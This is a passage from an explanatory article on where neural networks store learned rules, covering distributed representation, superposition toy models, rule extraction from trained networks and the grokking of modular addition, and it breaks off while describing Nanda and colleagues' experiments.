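# Where Neural Networks Store the Rules They Learn, and When Those Rules Can Be Read

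## What it means for a rule to be stored in one place or spread out

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training adjusts these numbers until the program's outputs fit a collection of examples, and the network learns rules that nobody wrote into it. A language model, a network trained to predict the next piece of a text, learns to close a quotation mark it has opened, and it can add pairs of numbers that never appeared together in its training text. A rule here is a regularity that determines the right output for a whole class of inputs, including ones the network has never seen.

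Training changes only the weights, so the rule has to be in them, but it is much less clear where. A small group of weights might store it, or it might depend on millions of weights that serve other rules too. Even someone who has found the relevant weights may be unable to explain in a few lines what they do. Interpretability, the study of the inner workings of trained networks, addresses both problems. Neither problem arises in an older kind of AI program, so it makes a useful comparison.

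### A rule that someone wrote down

An expert system gives specialist advice by applying rules from human experts. A Stanford group developed one such system, MYCIN, in the 1970s to advise doctors on bacterial infections. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* describes its two main parts as a knowledge base, which holds the medical rules, and an inference engine, the general code that applies them. Most of the knowledge has the form "If A and B, then C". Van Melle's *The Structure of the MYCIN System* gives a typical example, RULE036: if an organism is gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test), rod-shaped and able to live without oxygen, then conclude that it is a *Bacteroides*, with a certainty factor of 0.6. The certainty factor is the strength of the conclusion, expressed as a number between −1 and 1.

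To identify an organism, the engine fetches every rule that concludes something about identity and checks each rule's conditions. If a condition depends on an unknown fact, the engine looks for rules that would establish that fact, and if that fails, it asks the doctor. No rule calls another by name, so if a programmer deletes RULE036, the rest of the roughly 500 rules run as before. When a doctor asks why a question has come up, the program explains by showing the rule that the engine is trying to apply. Because nearly all the rules use a small set of standard predicates, the program can also search them, for example to find every rule that involves blood cultures.

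This picture is a little too simple. In *The Myth of Modularity in Rule-Based Systems*, Heckerman and Horvitz (2013) separate two claims that are often confused: that a rule can be added or deleted without rewriting the others, and that it stays *correct* whatever the others contain. MYCIN's rules satisfy the first claim and mostly fail the second. Suppose there are three urns: one holds equal numbers of black and white balls, one only white, and one only black. Someone draws a ball from an unknown urn, puts it back and draws again. A black ball on the first draw is no evidence for the mixed urn, but a black ball after a white one proves it. The rule "if black, then the mixed urn" therefore has no fixed strength, since the right number is 0 or 1 depending on what else has happened. The 0.6 in RULE036 has the same problem. Rules that hold with certainty, such as rules of arithmetic, do not.

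### Weights, neurons and layers

A neuron in an artificial network multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the results and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a nonlinear function. A common choice is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the outputs of the previous one as its inputs. A layer of 1,000 neurons with 1,000 inputs has a million weights. The neurons' outputs for a given input to the network are called its activations. One can treat a layer's activations as a point in a space with one axis per neuron, and a *direction* in that space is a particular mixture of neurons.

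Language models use a design called the transformer, which splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token's position. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its result back in. Attention heads move information between positions. Each head computes how relevant each earlier position is to the current one, then copies over a mixture of information from those positions, weighted by relevance. Feed-forward layers, also called MLP layers, are blocks of ordinary neurons that work on each position separately. At the end, the stream at the last position is used to compute a score for every possible next token. Because all these parts write to the same stream, any later layer can use the output of an earlier head, and a single rule can easily depend on several heads and layers.

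Training usually means gradient descent, starting from random weights. The procedure runs some examples through the network and computes the loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs were. It then calculates how quickly the loss would change if each weight moved a little, shifts each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many times. In stochastic gradient descent (SGD), each step uses a small random batch of examples. The loss normally measures only the outputs, so nothing in the procedure directly rewards keeping a rule in one place unless a designer adds a term for it.

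Lillicrap and Kording (2019) point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, while the trained network's knowledge is stored in millions of weights. They conclude that the code is much easier to understand than the network it produces.

### Local and distributed representation

The terms "local" and "distributed" come from connectionism, the research programme of the 1980s that modelled thought with networks of simple units. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, call a representation local if it uses one unit for each entity. A distributed representation uses a pattern of activity over many units for each entity, and each unit helps represent many entities.

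Their account of storage explains why an item in a distributed memory has no single location. To store a new item without wiping out the old ones, the network changes a very large number of weights very slightly. The small changes all push the same way for the new pattern, so their effects add up. For unrelated patterns, some changes help and others hinder, so their effects mostly cancel. Every weight ends up involved in storing many items.

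The benefit of spreading knowledge across shared units is generalisation. Suppose the network learns that chimpanzees like onions. This changes the weights leaving the units that are active for chimpanzees. Many of those units are also active for gorillas, so the network becomes more likely to predict that gorillas like onions too. An expert system would need a separate rule for gorillas. If the network later learns that gibbons and orangutans dislike onions, the corrections move the knowledge from the units common to all apes to the ones that distinguish chimpanzees. When items are unrelated, the same overlap causes interference.

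A network whose representations are distributed in this sense can still have specialised regions. Hinton and colleagues expected different modules for things such as mental images and sentence structures, with distributed patterns inside each. They described such representations as "local at a global scale but global at a local scale". So whether a rule counts as localised can depend on whether one looks at layers or neurons.

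They also showed that sharing can be efficient. Suppose each unit responds to a zone of some feature space, and the zones overlap. Widening the zones makes each unit less precise, but the combination of active units then locates a feature more precisely. With n units, zones of radius r and a k-dimensional space, accuracy grows in proportion to n·r^(k−1), so doubling the radius in six dimensions improves it 32-fold. This "coarse coding" works only if few features are present at once, because when many are crowded together, the active units no longer show which ones are there.

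"Distributed" soon acquired several meanings, which the philosopher Tim van Gelder sorted out in 1991 and LibreTexts' *Local versus Distributed Representations* summarises. In the weak sense, an item is distributed if it is *extended*, meaning that it takes up many units. A rule stored in ten neurons that serve no other purpose is distributed in this sense, and someone could remove all ten without harming any other rule. Van Gelder's thesis, *Distributed Representation*, defines distribution more strictly, as superposition, in which the same resources carry several contents at once. Removing a rule takes more work when its storage is extended, but when its storage is shared, removing it also damages other contents.

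*Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) uses an example of coloured shapes to argue that neurons can share the work of representing something in two ways. With four colours and four shapes, a local code needs 16 neurons, one per combination. A second code uses eight, one for each colour and one for each shape, and represents a green square by switching on "green" and "square". Olah calls this composition. Each object is spread over two neurons, but each neuron has one clear meaning, so a reader can interpret them one at a time. A third code gives each of the 16 combinations its own on-off pattern over four neurons. This is the most extreme form of superposition, in which no neuron means anything by itself.

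The two forms share a limited number of neuron states, so using more of one leaves less room for the other. Four on-off neurons have 16 possible states. Four features that can occur in any combination use all 16, and so do 16 items that never occur together, with one state each. A network can mix the two forms when features can combine but rarely do, because the rare combinations leave states free. Van Gelder's definition covers both forms. Current research on language models uses "superposition" more narrowly, to mean that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions.

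### Three features in two neurons

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that trained networks really do this, using a model small enough to work through by hand. A list of features x goes in. The model squeezes it into a smaller number of middle units, h = Wx, and then tries to rebuild the list as ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where W is a table of weights, Wᵀ the same table with rows and columns swapped, and b a set of biases. (The middle units here only add; the nonlinear step comes at the output.)

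Let there be three features, A, B and C, and two middle units. Three directions cannot all be at right angles in a plane. If the features matter equally and occur equally often, the best way to share the plane is an equilateral triangle, with the directions 120 degrees apart:

A = (1, 0), B = (−½, √3/2), C = (−½, −√3/2)

To read a feature back, the model measures how far the activity points along that feature's direction. Each direction scores 1 against itself and −½ against the other two. That −½ is the interference. With the biases at zero, and each feature either off (0) or on (1), the results are these:

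| Features on | Sums before the ReLU (A, B, C) | Output | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, −½, −½ | 1, 0, 0 | 0 |
| A and B | ½, ½, −1 | ½, ½, 0 | ½ |
| A, B and C | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 3 |

When one feature is on, all the interference is negative, so the ReLU removes it. When two are on, each comes back at half strength. When three are on, their directions cancel and none of them comes back.

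The error from sharing therefore depends on how often features are on together. If each feature is on with probability p, independently of the others, the triangle's average squared error is 1.5p² + 1.5p³. The alternative is to give A and B a unit each and always output the average value, p, for C, which gives an error of p(1 − p). The two errors are equal at p = 1/3. At p = 0.01, the triangle's error is about 1/65 of the alternative's, and at p = 0.5 it is more than twice the alternative's.

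Larger versions behave the same way. The models trained in *Toy Models of Superposition* had 20 features of decreasing importance and five middle units. When all 20 features were always active, the models kept only the five most important. As the features became rarer, the models stored more of them, and the less important ones began sharing dimensions first. A linear model, without the ReLU, never stored more than five.

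Both units store B. Removing the second unit leaves A's output unchanged, but B and C then both produce the output (0, ¼, ¼), so they can no longer be told apart. Removing the first unit instead eliminates A, while B and C survive at three-quarters strength. A appears to be stored in the first unit alone only because of how the triangle happens to be turned. Rotating all three directions by 40 degrees spreads A over both units but changes none of the outputs, since they depend only on the angles between directions.

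In a real network, the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which gives features some reason to line up with the neurons' axes, but often they don't. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, gives the example of one neuron that fires for city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names. Neurons like this are called polysemantic, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes them as a pervasive problem in state-of-the-art models. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) suggests that a network may give its most important or frequent features their own neurons and make the rest share neurons. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how much of their toy model's behaviour carries over to real networks.

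A rule links features to outputs or to other features. If those features lie along shared directions, the weights that implement the rule connect to neurons that other rules also use.

### What "localised" can mean

Someone who reports that a rule is localised may have done any of three quite different things.

They may have *decoded* it by training a simple classifier, called a probe, to read some piece of information off a few units. If the probe succeeds, the information is present in those units, but the network may not use it, since a unit can carry a readable signal while all its outgoing weights are zero. The network also may not represent the information as a single feature. Olah notes that in the 16-neuron code for coloured shapes, a probe for "red" would work very well, although the code has no feature for red, only separate neurons for red circles, red squares and so on.

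Researchers may have changed or removed a few units and seen the behaviour change, an experiment known as ablation. This is evidence about causes, but it can implicate the wrong part of the network. Removing a head that only carries the digits of a sum to the place where the adding happens would also ruin the answers. LibreTexts describes a debate in neuropsychology over a version of this problem. When brain damage abolishes one ability and spares another, it is natural to infer that the lost ability had its own location. Martha Farah challenged that inference in 1994 with three networks thought to be distributed. Local damage to them produced selective losses much like those of patients. Medler, Dawson and Kingstone replied in 2005 that nobody had checked whether such networks were distributed internally. They trained one on a logic problem, worked out what each of its 16 hidden units did,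 and then damaged the units one at a time. The more local a unit's function, the more severe and specific the loss. Their result supports the old inference for that network, but they could not have shown this from the damage alone, without first interpreting the units.

Researchers may instead have *edited* the rule, changing a limited set of weights so that the network follows a different rule but otherwise behaves as before. Here too, the edit can succeed somewhere other than where the original computation takes place. For example, in a network that only adds, moving every output label up by one changes the rule from "add" to "add, then add one". This edit changes only the last layer, while the earlier layers still add. Conversely, a unit can be essential to a rule and still be a bad place to edit it, because many other rules also depend on its weights.

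### When a rule counts as readable

RULE036 is short, it determines what MYCIN will conclude about organisms nobody has tested yet, and anyone who changes its 0.6 to 0.3 knows what will happen. By this high standard, a description of a trained network's weights counts as a readable rule if it is short and correctly predicts both the network's behaviour on new inputs and the effect of changing the weights.

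All of these conditions are needed. A complete list of the weights predicts the network's behavior without explaining it, and an explanation that fits a few examples may fail on the next one. The last condition is the hardest to meet. "This network adds" is short and may be right for every pair of numbers, but it describes only the outputs and can't be used to predict what would happen if someone deleted a neuron. Rule extraction, which turns a trained network into a list of if-then rules, faces the same objection whenever the list only reproduces the network's answers.

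A rule can also be readable without being stored in one place. In the triangle model, no feature has its own unit, yet one sentence describes the model: the three features point in directions 120 degrees apart, A points along the first unit's axis, and negative readings are set to zero. The angles alone are enough to work out each row of the table above, and with A's direction we can also work out the damage from removing either unit. Conversely, a rule could be stored in one small block of weights and have no description shorter than the block.

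### Why rules might spread

The training method may be one reason rules end up spread out. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) proposes that ordinary SGD tends to produce "fractured entangled representation". Fractured means that the network holds several disconnected versions of what should be one ability, such as separate machinery for arithmetic in calculus problems and in physics problems. Entangled means that features that should be independent affect one another, as when the neurons that change hair colour in a picture also alter the foliage behind it. As evidence, the paper compares small networks that draw the same image. Those found by an open-ended evolutionary search were far more orderly inside than those trained with SGD.

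If this is right, better data alone will not prevent rules from being spread out. But the comparison with evolutionary search changes more than the training algorithm, because the search also had no fixed target and grew its networks from smaller ones. Kumar and colleagues do not claim that SGD must always have this result, and they expect evolution to produce the same disorder when it aims at a single fixed goal, so the fixed goal may contribute more to the disorder than the gradients do.

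A second explanation concerns the training data. When there are too few examples, storing them one by one can be easier than finding what they have in common, and a network that fits a wrong label has to store an exception no rule covers. *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (Henighan, Carter and colleagues, 2023) showed the first of these effects in the toy model, using 10,000 features, each active one time in a thousand, and two middle units. After training on a small dataset, the model had memorised the training examples, which sat at the corners of a regular polygon, while the directions of the features looked disordered. With thousands of examples, it switched to representing five real features, arranged in a pentagon, and mostly did not represent the rest. At dataset sizes in between, the model was hard to interpret, and its error on new data rose before it fell. Adam Jermyn,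 who replicated the work, found that the switch came once each feature had appeared roughly ten times.

The best-known argument on this side comes from grokking, a sudden rise in accuracy on unseen examples long after a network has fitted its training examples. Researchers usually take this to mean that the network memorised first and came to rely on a general rule later. A network full of scattered special cases might then just be undertrained, and enough data and computation would make its rules compact. The argument has force because researchers have seen this change happen within a single training run. But "compact" need not mean that each feature has its own unit. In the pentagon of Henighan and colleagues, five features share two units. More data changed what the model stored and removed the memorised examples, but it gave no feature a unit of its own.

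Finally, a rule may look spread out only because of the units used to describe it. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes the superposition view, on which a neuron's axis need not match the directions the network learns. The rotated triangle is the simplest case, where A involves both units when described in terms of units but is a single direction when described in terms of directions. Elhage and colleagues suggest that real networks may be noisy simulations of much larger, sparser ones in which every feature would have its own neuron. On this view, a short description of an ordinary trained network already exists, and finding it requires a better choice of units but no retraining. However, an analyst with enough freedom to invent units can make almost any computation look simple by hiding the complexity in the units' definitions. The description's length therefore has to include those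 definitions, and the analyst has to be able to use the new units to predict what happens when someone changes the weights.

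## Turning small trained networks into if-then rules

In the early 1990s, several research groups tried to translate trained networks into if-then rules like those in expert systems. Networks often classified new cases more accurately than programs that learned rules directly, but nobody could check how they reached their results. The networks were tiny by today's standards, so researchers could at least examine every weight.

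### A network that starts from rules

Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, made rules easier to extract by choosing networks built from rules that experts had already written. Their program KBANN (for "knowledge-based artificial neural network") turns the experts' rules, which can be incomplete or partly wrong, into a network, and ordinary training then corrects it.

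To encode the rule "A if B and C", KBANN creates a unit for A and gives it large weights from the units for B and C. It sets A's threshold, the value that the weighted sum of its inputs must exceed to activate it, so that B and C together exceed it but neither does alone. Noordewier, Towell and Shavlik (1991), in *Training Knowledge-Based Neural Networks to Recognize Genes*, state the general principle that a unit should be active if and only if the conclusion of its rule is true. If two rules have the same conclusion, each gets its own unit, and either one can activate the conclusion's unit. KBANN also adds links with weights near zero so that training can learn conditions the experts missed.

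After training, each unit keeps the name of the conclusion it started with. Translating the network back into rules relies on these names, so it assumes training has not changed what the units stand for. Towell and Shavlik examined their trained networks and found that these meanings were usually quite stable. They also assume that each unit is almost fully on or off, so that a link contributes either its whole weight or nothing. Translating a unit then means finding which combinations of inputs push its sum over the threshold.

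### From weights to a rule

The standard methods of the time, which Towell and Shavlik call SUBSET, tried roughly every combination of inputs, but the number of combinations doubles with each added input. Their own method, MofN, looks for rules of the form "if at least M of these N conditions hold".

Here is how it would treat a neuron with invented weights. The neuron has six yes-or-no inputs and a threshold of 10.7:

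| Input | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 4.1 | 4.0 | 3.9 | 4.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

1. *Group similar weights.* The method keeps merging the closest groups until no two are within 0.25 of each other. This leaves {A, B, C, D} and {E, F}.
2. *Average each group.* A to D now all have weight 4.0, and E and F have 0.5.
3. *Drop groups that cannot matter.* E and F add at most 1.0. Two of the strong inputs give 8.0, which is too little even with that help, and three give 12.0, which is enough without it. So E and F go. In less clear-cut cases, the method also drops a group if no training example needs it.
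4. *Retrain the thresholds, with the weights frozen.* Averaging and dropping can change when a neuron switches on, and this step repairs the damage. Here there is none.
5. *Write the neuron as a weighted rule.* It is on if 4.0 times the number of true inputs among A, B, C and D exceeds 10.7.
6. *Remove the numbers where possible.* The neuron is on if at least 3 of A, B, C and D hold.

This rule is also exactly right for the original weights. With only two of the strong inputs on, the largest possible sum is 9.1, and with three on, the smallest is 11.9. Without the "at least M of N" form, we would need four rules, one for each set of three strong inputs.

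The small weights would matter if the threshold were 8.8. Two strong inputs would then fall short alone but reach the threshold if E and F were both on, so the rule would become "at least 3 of A, B, C and D, or 2 of them together with both E and F".

### Recognising promoters

Towell and Shavlik tested the method on promoters, short stretches of DNA where a protein attaches to start reading a gene. They had 53 promoters and 53 other sequences, each 57 letters long. The network had 228 inputs, four for each position in the sequence (one each for A, G, T and C). The starting rules came from the biological literature and required exact matches at two binding sites, plus a pattern related to the twist of the DNA. These rules were so strict that they recognised none of the 53 promoters.

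The trained network had about 3,000 links. The rules MofN extracted matched the network's answers on 99% of the training examples, and their accuracy on unseen examples did not differ significantly from the network's. SUBSET extracted 322 rules with 1,582 conditions in total, but they agreed with the network only 87% of the time.

After the network had trained on all the examples, MofN produced nine rules. Some are easy to read. One, for example, recognises the binding site about 35 letters before the gene if at least three of five particular letters are in place. But five of the nine still contain numerical weights, because the method keeps a weighted sum whenever replacing it would take more than five rules. Towell and Shavlik admit that the result is "somewhat murky". It was still informative about biology, because the rules about the twist of the DNA had disappeared, and other rule-learning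 programs also dropped them or rarely used them.

The extracted rules describe the network's successes much better than its mistakes, despite the 99% figure. On the few training examples that the network got wrong, the rules agreed with it only 10% of the time. This difference can be an advantage. In a second task, finding the points where cells cut superfluous stretches out of a gene, the rules were more accurate than the network on unseen examples. Towell and Shavlik think that the network had fitted accidents of its training examples, and that extraction removed the small weights responsible. If so, some of the spread in these networks came from too little data, not from the rule. But then the extracted rules are a cleaned-up version of the network rather than a full description of it. The tests also compared only answers, not the effects of changing a weight.

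### Rules that need no meaningful neurons

MofN requires each neuron to stand for something. Thrun's *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations* avoids this requirement by analysing the network as a whole. Its technique, validity interval analysis, proves rules by contradiction.

Suppose we want to prove that the output is "safe" whenever the inputs lie within certain ranges. We assume the opposite, that some input in those ranges produces "unsafe", and give each unit an interval in which its activation must then lie. Working forwards, the procedure calculates the smallest and largest sum each unit could receive and narrows its interval accordingly. Working backwards, it excludes activations in earlier layers that could not produce activations within the later layers' intervals. If an interval ends up empty, no such input exists and the rule is proved.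 To find rules, Thrun started from a single example and gradually widened the input ranges for as long as the proof still worked.

Thrun applied this to a network that had learned from 8,192 examples how a robot arm's five joint angles determine the position of its tip. Some positions are unsafe because the arm would hit the table. One of the proved rules is simple: the arm is safe if the second joint is at 90.5 degrees or less and the third is at 27.3 degrees or less, whatever the other joints do. This rule covers 17.1% of all configurations, but most of the others covered far less. On average, the first 10 rules covered 30.2% of the space, the first 100 covered 47.8%, and 10,000 covered 84.4%. The boundary between safe and unsafe is curved, while each rule describes a box with straight sides, so filling the gaps takes ever smaller boxes. All 10,000 rules are proved, but nobody could learn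 much from reading them. Thrun doubted that any method would ever turn arbitrary networks into compact and accurate rule sets.

Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, went further and ignored the weights. Their algorithm, TREPAN, builds a decision tree, a branching series of questions that leads to an answer. It invents examples, has the network classify them, and chooses questions that reproduce the network's answers. Because it can invent unlimited examples, it uses at least 1,000 to choose each question, even deep in the tree, where only a handful of the original examples would be left. A question can test whether at least m of n conditions are true. TREPAN first extends the branch where it can gain the most agreement with the network, and in the paper's experiments it stopped at 15 questions.

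The table compares its trees with those of C4.5, a standard program that learns trees directly from the data. All percentages are for unseen examples.

| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN agreement with network | Questions (C4.5 / TREPAN) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 17.5 / 11.8 |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 11.2 / 9.2 |
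| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 155.0 / 10.0 |
| Votes in Congress | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 20.1 / 11.2 |

TREPAN's trees were smaller than C4.5's and more accurate in every task, although the difference for promoters was not statistically significant. So querying the network had some benefit. But even on promoters, with a larger set of examples than in the earlier tests, the tree and the network gave different answers in about one case in seven.

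Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, also applied TREPAN to networks that predicted exchange rates and controlled elevators. The method is this general because it needs only a model's answers. It would work equally well on a program that has no trained weights and classifies a new case by finding the most similar stored example. A TREPAN tree therefore can't show where a network stores a rule.

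### When a faithful rule set is too long

The neuron with invented weights shows how quickly the number of rules can grow. If it has 20 weak inputs of weight 0.5 instead of two, and the threshold stays at 10.7, any two strong inputs together with any six weak ones switch it on. Writing out that case alone takes 232,560 plain if-then rules. The "at least M of N" form can still express it in one line, but only because the weak weights are all equal. In most trained networks the weights all differ, so we have to choose between treating them as equal, which introduces errors, and writing out a much longer set of rules.

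In *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks*, Odense and d'Avila Garcez (2020) measured this trade-off one layer at a time. For each neuron, they searched for the M-of-N rule that minimized the sum of its error and a penalty for its length when written out as plain if-then rules. Raising the penalty gives shorter but less accurate rules. For one neuron in a network that classified pictures of clothing, the most accurate of three rules was "at least 5 of 13", which stands for 1,287 plain rules with five conditions each. Compared with that rule, "at least 3 of 4", which stands for only four plain rules, made about 1.7 times as many errors, and a rule with a single condition made about five times as many.

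Odense and d'Avila Garcez then tried networks that read handwritten digits. In a standard one, short rules described the final layer with 98.7% accuracy, but no rules of any length were accurate for the layer before it. They suspect that many of that layer's inputs are too weak individually to include in a rule but strong enough together to change the result, like the 20 weak inputs above. They also trained an ordinary network on promoters without starting rules, and their rules for its hidden units were 89% accurate. The 99% for KBANN's network measured agreement on final answers, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but the difference suggests that the starting rules helped.

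How well rules described a network also depended on how it was built and trained, even for the same task. Replacing the ReLU in the first two layers with tanh, which levels off for large positive and negative inputs, allowed much shorter rules with little loss of accuracy. When the early layers were first trained to reproduce the pictures, rules of any length no longer described the final layer accurately. Odense and d'Avila Garcez tentatively concluded that extracting rules from hidden layers may be infeasible because networks spread their concepts over many neurons. But their search covered only M-of-N rules for single neurons, so it could have missed a simple rule carried by a group of neurons.

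### Reading a rule from a group of neurons

Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, found rules of this kind. They trained a network with 16 inputs, 16 hidden neurons and one output to answer "true" if both inputs in any of eight specific pairs were on. The raw table of weights looked like noise, so they sorted the inputs by pair and the neurons by whether they pushed the output up or down. They then looked mostly at whether each weight was positive or negative.

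The two inputs of a pair have almost identical weights to each neuron that raises the output. For example, inputs 3 and 11 form a pair, and both have positive weights to the same six neurons. Each of these neurons has a negative bias, so one input alone has little effect, but both together overcome the bias.

The pairs share neurons. Neuron 4 responds to four different pairs, and also when inputs 3 and 4 are on, although they belong to different pairs. The network still gets this case right because inputs 3 and 4 share only two of these neurons, so the push towards "true" is weaker, and because neuron 3, which lowers the output, has positive weights from both inputs. For the genuine pair 3 and 11, neuron 3's two weights have opposite signs and largely cancel.

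When the network had enough training data, Adler and colleagues could almost always recover the whole formula from the first layer's weights, without running the network. They matched each input with the one whose weights were most similar, ignoring signs. The method stopped working when there was too little data for the network to learn the rule well.

Training spread the eight pairs over shared neurons even though the network had 16 neurons, enough for each pair to have its own, and plenty of correct data. A shortage of neurons or data therefore can't explain the spread. Adler and colleagues suggest that there are many more solutions with shared neurons than with separate ones, so gradient descent is more likely to land on a shared one, but they have not tested this idea. The rule could still be read by looking at sets of neurons rather than single neurons. However, in larger experiments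 with conditions of four inputs each, the networks began making errors on their training data at about the point where there were as many conditions as hidden neurons.

### Checking and proving extracted rules

Wurm (2025), in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, proved that checking whether a ReLU network always obeys a given rule is co-NP-complete, including for M-of-N rules. A single counterexample shows that a rule is false, and checking the counterexample is quick. But confirming a true rule requires excluding every possible counterexample, and no known method does this quickly for all networks. There are about 2 × 10³⁴ possible DNA sequences of 57 letters, so testing them one by one is impractical. Small or well-structured networks can still be easy to check. Thrun's intervals are one way around the problem. They never prove a false rule, although they sometimes fail to prove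 a true one.

Hara and Watanabe (2026), in *Learning Programs as Neural Networks for Generalization and Reuse*, proved that small trained networks are equivalent to logical formulas. Their networks learned 14 relations in family trees and graphs, such as "has a father" or "can be reached within six steps". Each network applies one small circuit, with at most 12 hidden units, to every person or point, and training determines which connections remain. To extract a formula, their program divides all possible inputs into cases and calculates the interval of possible outputs in each. In one "has a father" circuit, the output is always about −8.4 for a person with no father in the data and about 15.4 for a person with one. A positive output means "true", so the circuit computes exactly "there is someone who is this person's father". A second program checks that the extracted formula is logically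 equivalent to the intended one for family trees or graphs of any finite size.

The proof succeeded in 74 of 100 attempts on the ten main tasks and 22 of 40 on four supporting ones. Of the 108 circuits that made no mistakes on the test data, 12 remained unproved, and trying to prove them exposed errors in two. These two were supposed to check how many connections a point had, but they gave the right answer only if the graph also contained a point that was not red. At least one other unproved circuit was correct.

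Even a proved formula can be far too long to read at first. The extraction procedure produced a formula of 355,428 characters for "is next to a red point", which the program then simplified to a short statement that some neighbour is red. The formulas could also differ from the intended ones. One circuit for "within six steps" combined two circuits learned earlier, for two steps and for four, in the opposite order from the target formula. When Hara and Watanabe switched off reused circuits one at a time, errors increased every time, so the networks did depend on the parts that appeared in the formulas.

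### What people supplied

These successes needed a lot of help from people. Hara and Watanabe used a checker that already had the correct formula, and they decided which earlier circuits each task could reuse. Adler and colleagues' matching procedure relies on knowing that the formula consists of pairs. The promoter network had 228 inputs, but each extracted rule for a binding site involves a stretch of fewer than ten letters because the starting rules had pointed to those stretches.

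Discrete inputs also helped. A letter of DNA is either T or not, but a joint angle can take any value, so Thrun's rules multiplied near the boundary. Wurm proved more generally that no finite set of if-then rules of the usual kinds can pin down the exact numerical output of a ReLU network unless that output is constant. Such rules only link regions of inputs to regions of outputs, so wherever the output varies, someone could alter the network slightly without breaking any of them. With yes-or-no inputs and answers, a complete list of rules always exists, even if it is very long.

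Starting a network from faulty rules can also be worse than starting it from random weights. Towell and Shavlik tested KBANN on an artificial problem with 432 possible cases, in which the correct rule was "exactly two of these six conditions hold". They gave it 15 different faulty versions of the rule to start from. With seven of them, the network could not learn even its training examples. With the other eight, it learned the problem and MofN recovered the correct rule. An ordinary network with random starting weights reliably learned the same problem from 47% of the cases.

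## Modular addition: a simple rule stored across many neurons

Researchers started with less information about modular addition, because they knew the rule the network had to learn but not how the network would carry it out. They can now write down most of what the trained weights do.

Modular addition is clock arithmetic. Three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock, so 10 + 3 = 1 modulo 12. To add modulo p, we add as usual and keep the remainder after dividing by p. The network receives each number as a separate symbol, so nothing in the input shows that 4 comes after 3. There are only p² possible pairs of numbers to add, so researchers can test a network on all of them.

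### Accuracy that arrives late

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small transformers to fill in the blanks of such tables, mostly with modulus 97. Their best-known run used division instead of addition, with half of the table as training data. The network answered its training questions almost perfectly within 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the other half stayed very low until about step 100,000 and came close to perfect only after nearly a million steps. They named this delayed jump grokking.

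For x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the network memorised its examples but never generalised within the allotted time, even when trained on 95% of the table. When networks did generalise on other tables, their weights sometimes showed a pattern. When Power and colleagues plotted the output weights of a network trained on modular addition and joined each number to the one eight places later, the lines formed a ring.

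### Adding angles on a circle

A ring suits this task because adding angles on a circle gives the remainder automatically. If we place the numbers 0 to 4 on a circle, 72 degrees apart, 3 sits at 216 degrees and 4 at 288. Their angles add up to 504 degrees, which is one full turn plus 144 degrees, the position of 2.

A network works with coordinates instead of angles. It can store the number a as the pair cos(wa), sin(wa), where w = 2πk/p. The whole number k is the frequency, meaning how many times we go round the circle while counting from 0 to p. Two identities from school trigonometry then add the angles:

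cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

With k = 1, the number 3 becomes (−0.809, −0.588) and 4 becomes (0.309, −0.951). Applying the identities to these points gives (−0.809, 0.588), the point at 144 degrees. To choose an answer, the network scores each candidate c by cos(w(a + b − c)), which measures how closely c's point lines up with the result. The score is 1 for the right answer and lower for all others.

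| Candidate answer to 3 + 4 modulo 5 | Score with k = 1 | Score with k = 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.809 | 0.309 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.309 | −0.809 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.309 | −0.809 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.809 | 0.309 | −0.5 |

One frequency is enough to get this sum right, but a second one widens the gap between the right answer and the others, because the two waves peak together only at the right answer. The extra frequency matters much more when the modulus is large. At modulus 113, a single frequency gives the right answer a score of 1 and the best wrong answer 0.998, so a little noise could make the network choose the wrong one.

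### What the weights contained

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) found this procedure in a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and 512 neurons. The network had learned addition modulo 113 from 30% of the 12,769 possible questions.

Their main tool was the Fourier transform, which rewrites any list of numbers as a sum of waves without losing information. They first applied it to the embedding, the table of weights that turns each number into a list of 128 values. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies contributed substantially, and the rest of the network used five of them: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and the best wrong answer about 2.6.

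The same five frequencies appear at the output. The weights from the neurons to the 113 candidate answers form a table of 57,856 numbers. Ten waves, a cosine and a sine for each frequency, reproduce this table with an error below 0.55% of its size. Between the input and the output, the attention heads and neurons compute the products used in the trigonometric identities. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a formula with a single frequency explains over 85% of the variation in activity.

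Nanda and colleagues also changed the network and measured its loss, because a good fit doesn't prove that the network depends on the waves. Before the changes, the loss was about 2.4 × 10⁻⁷.

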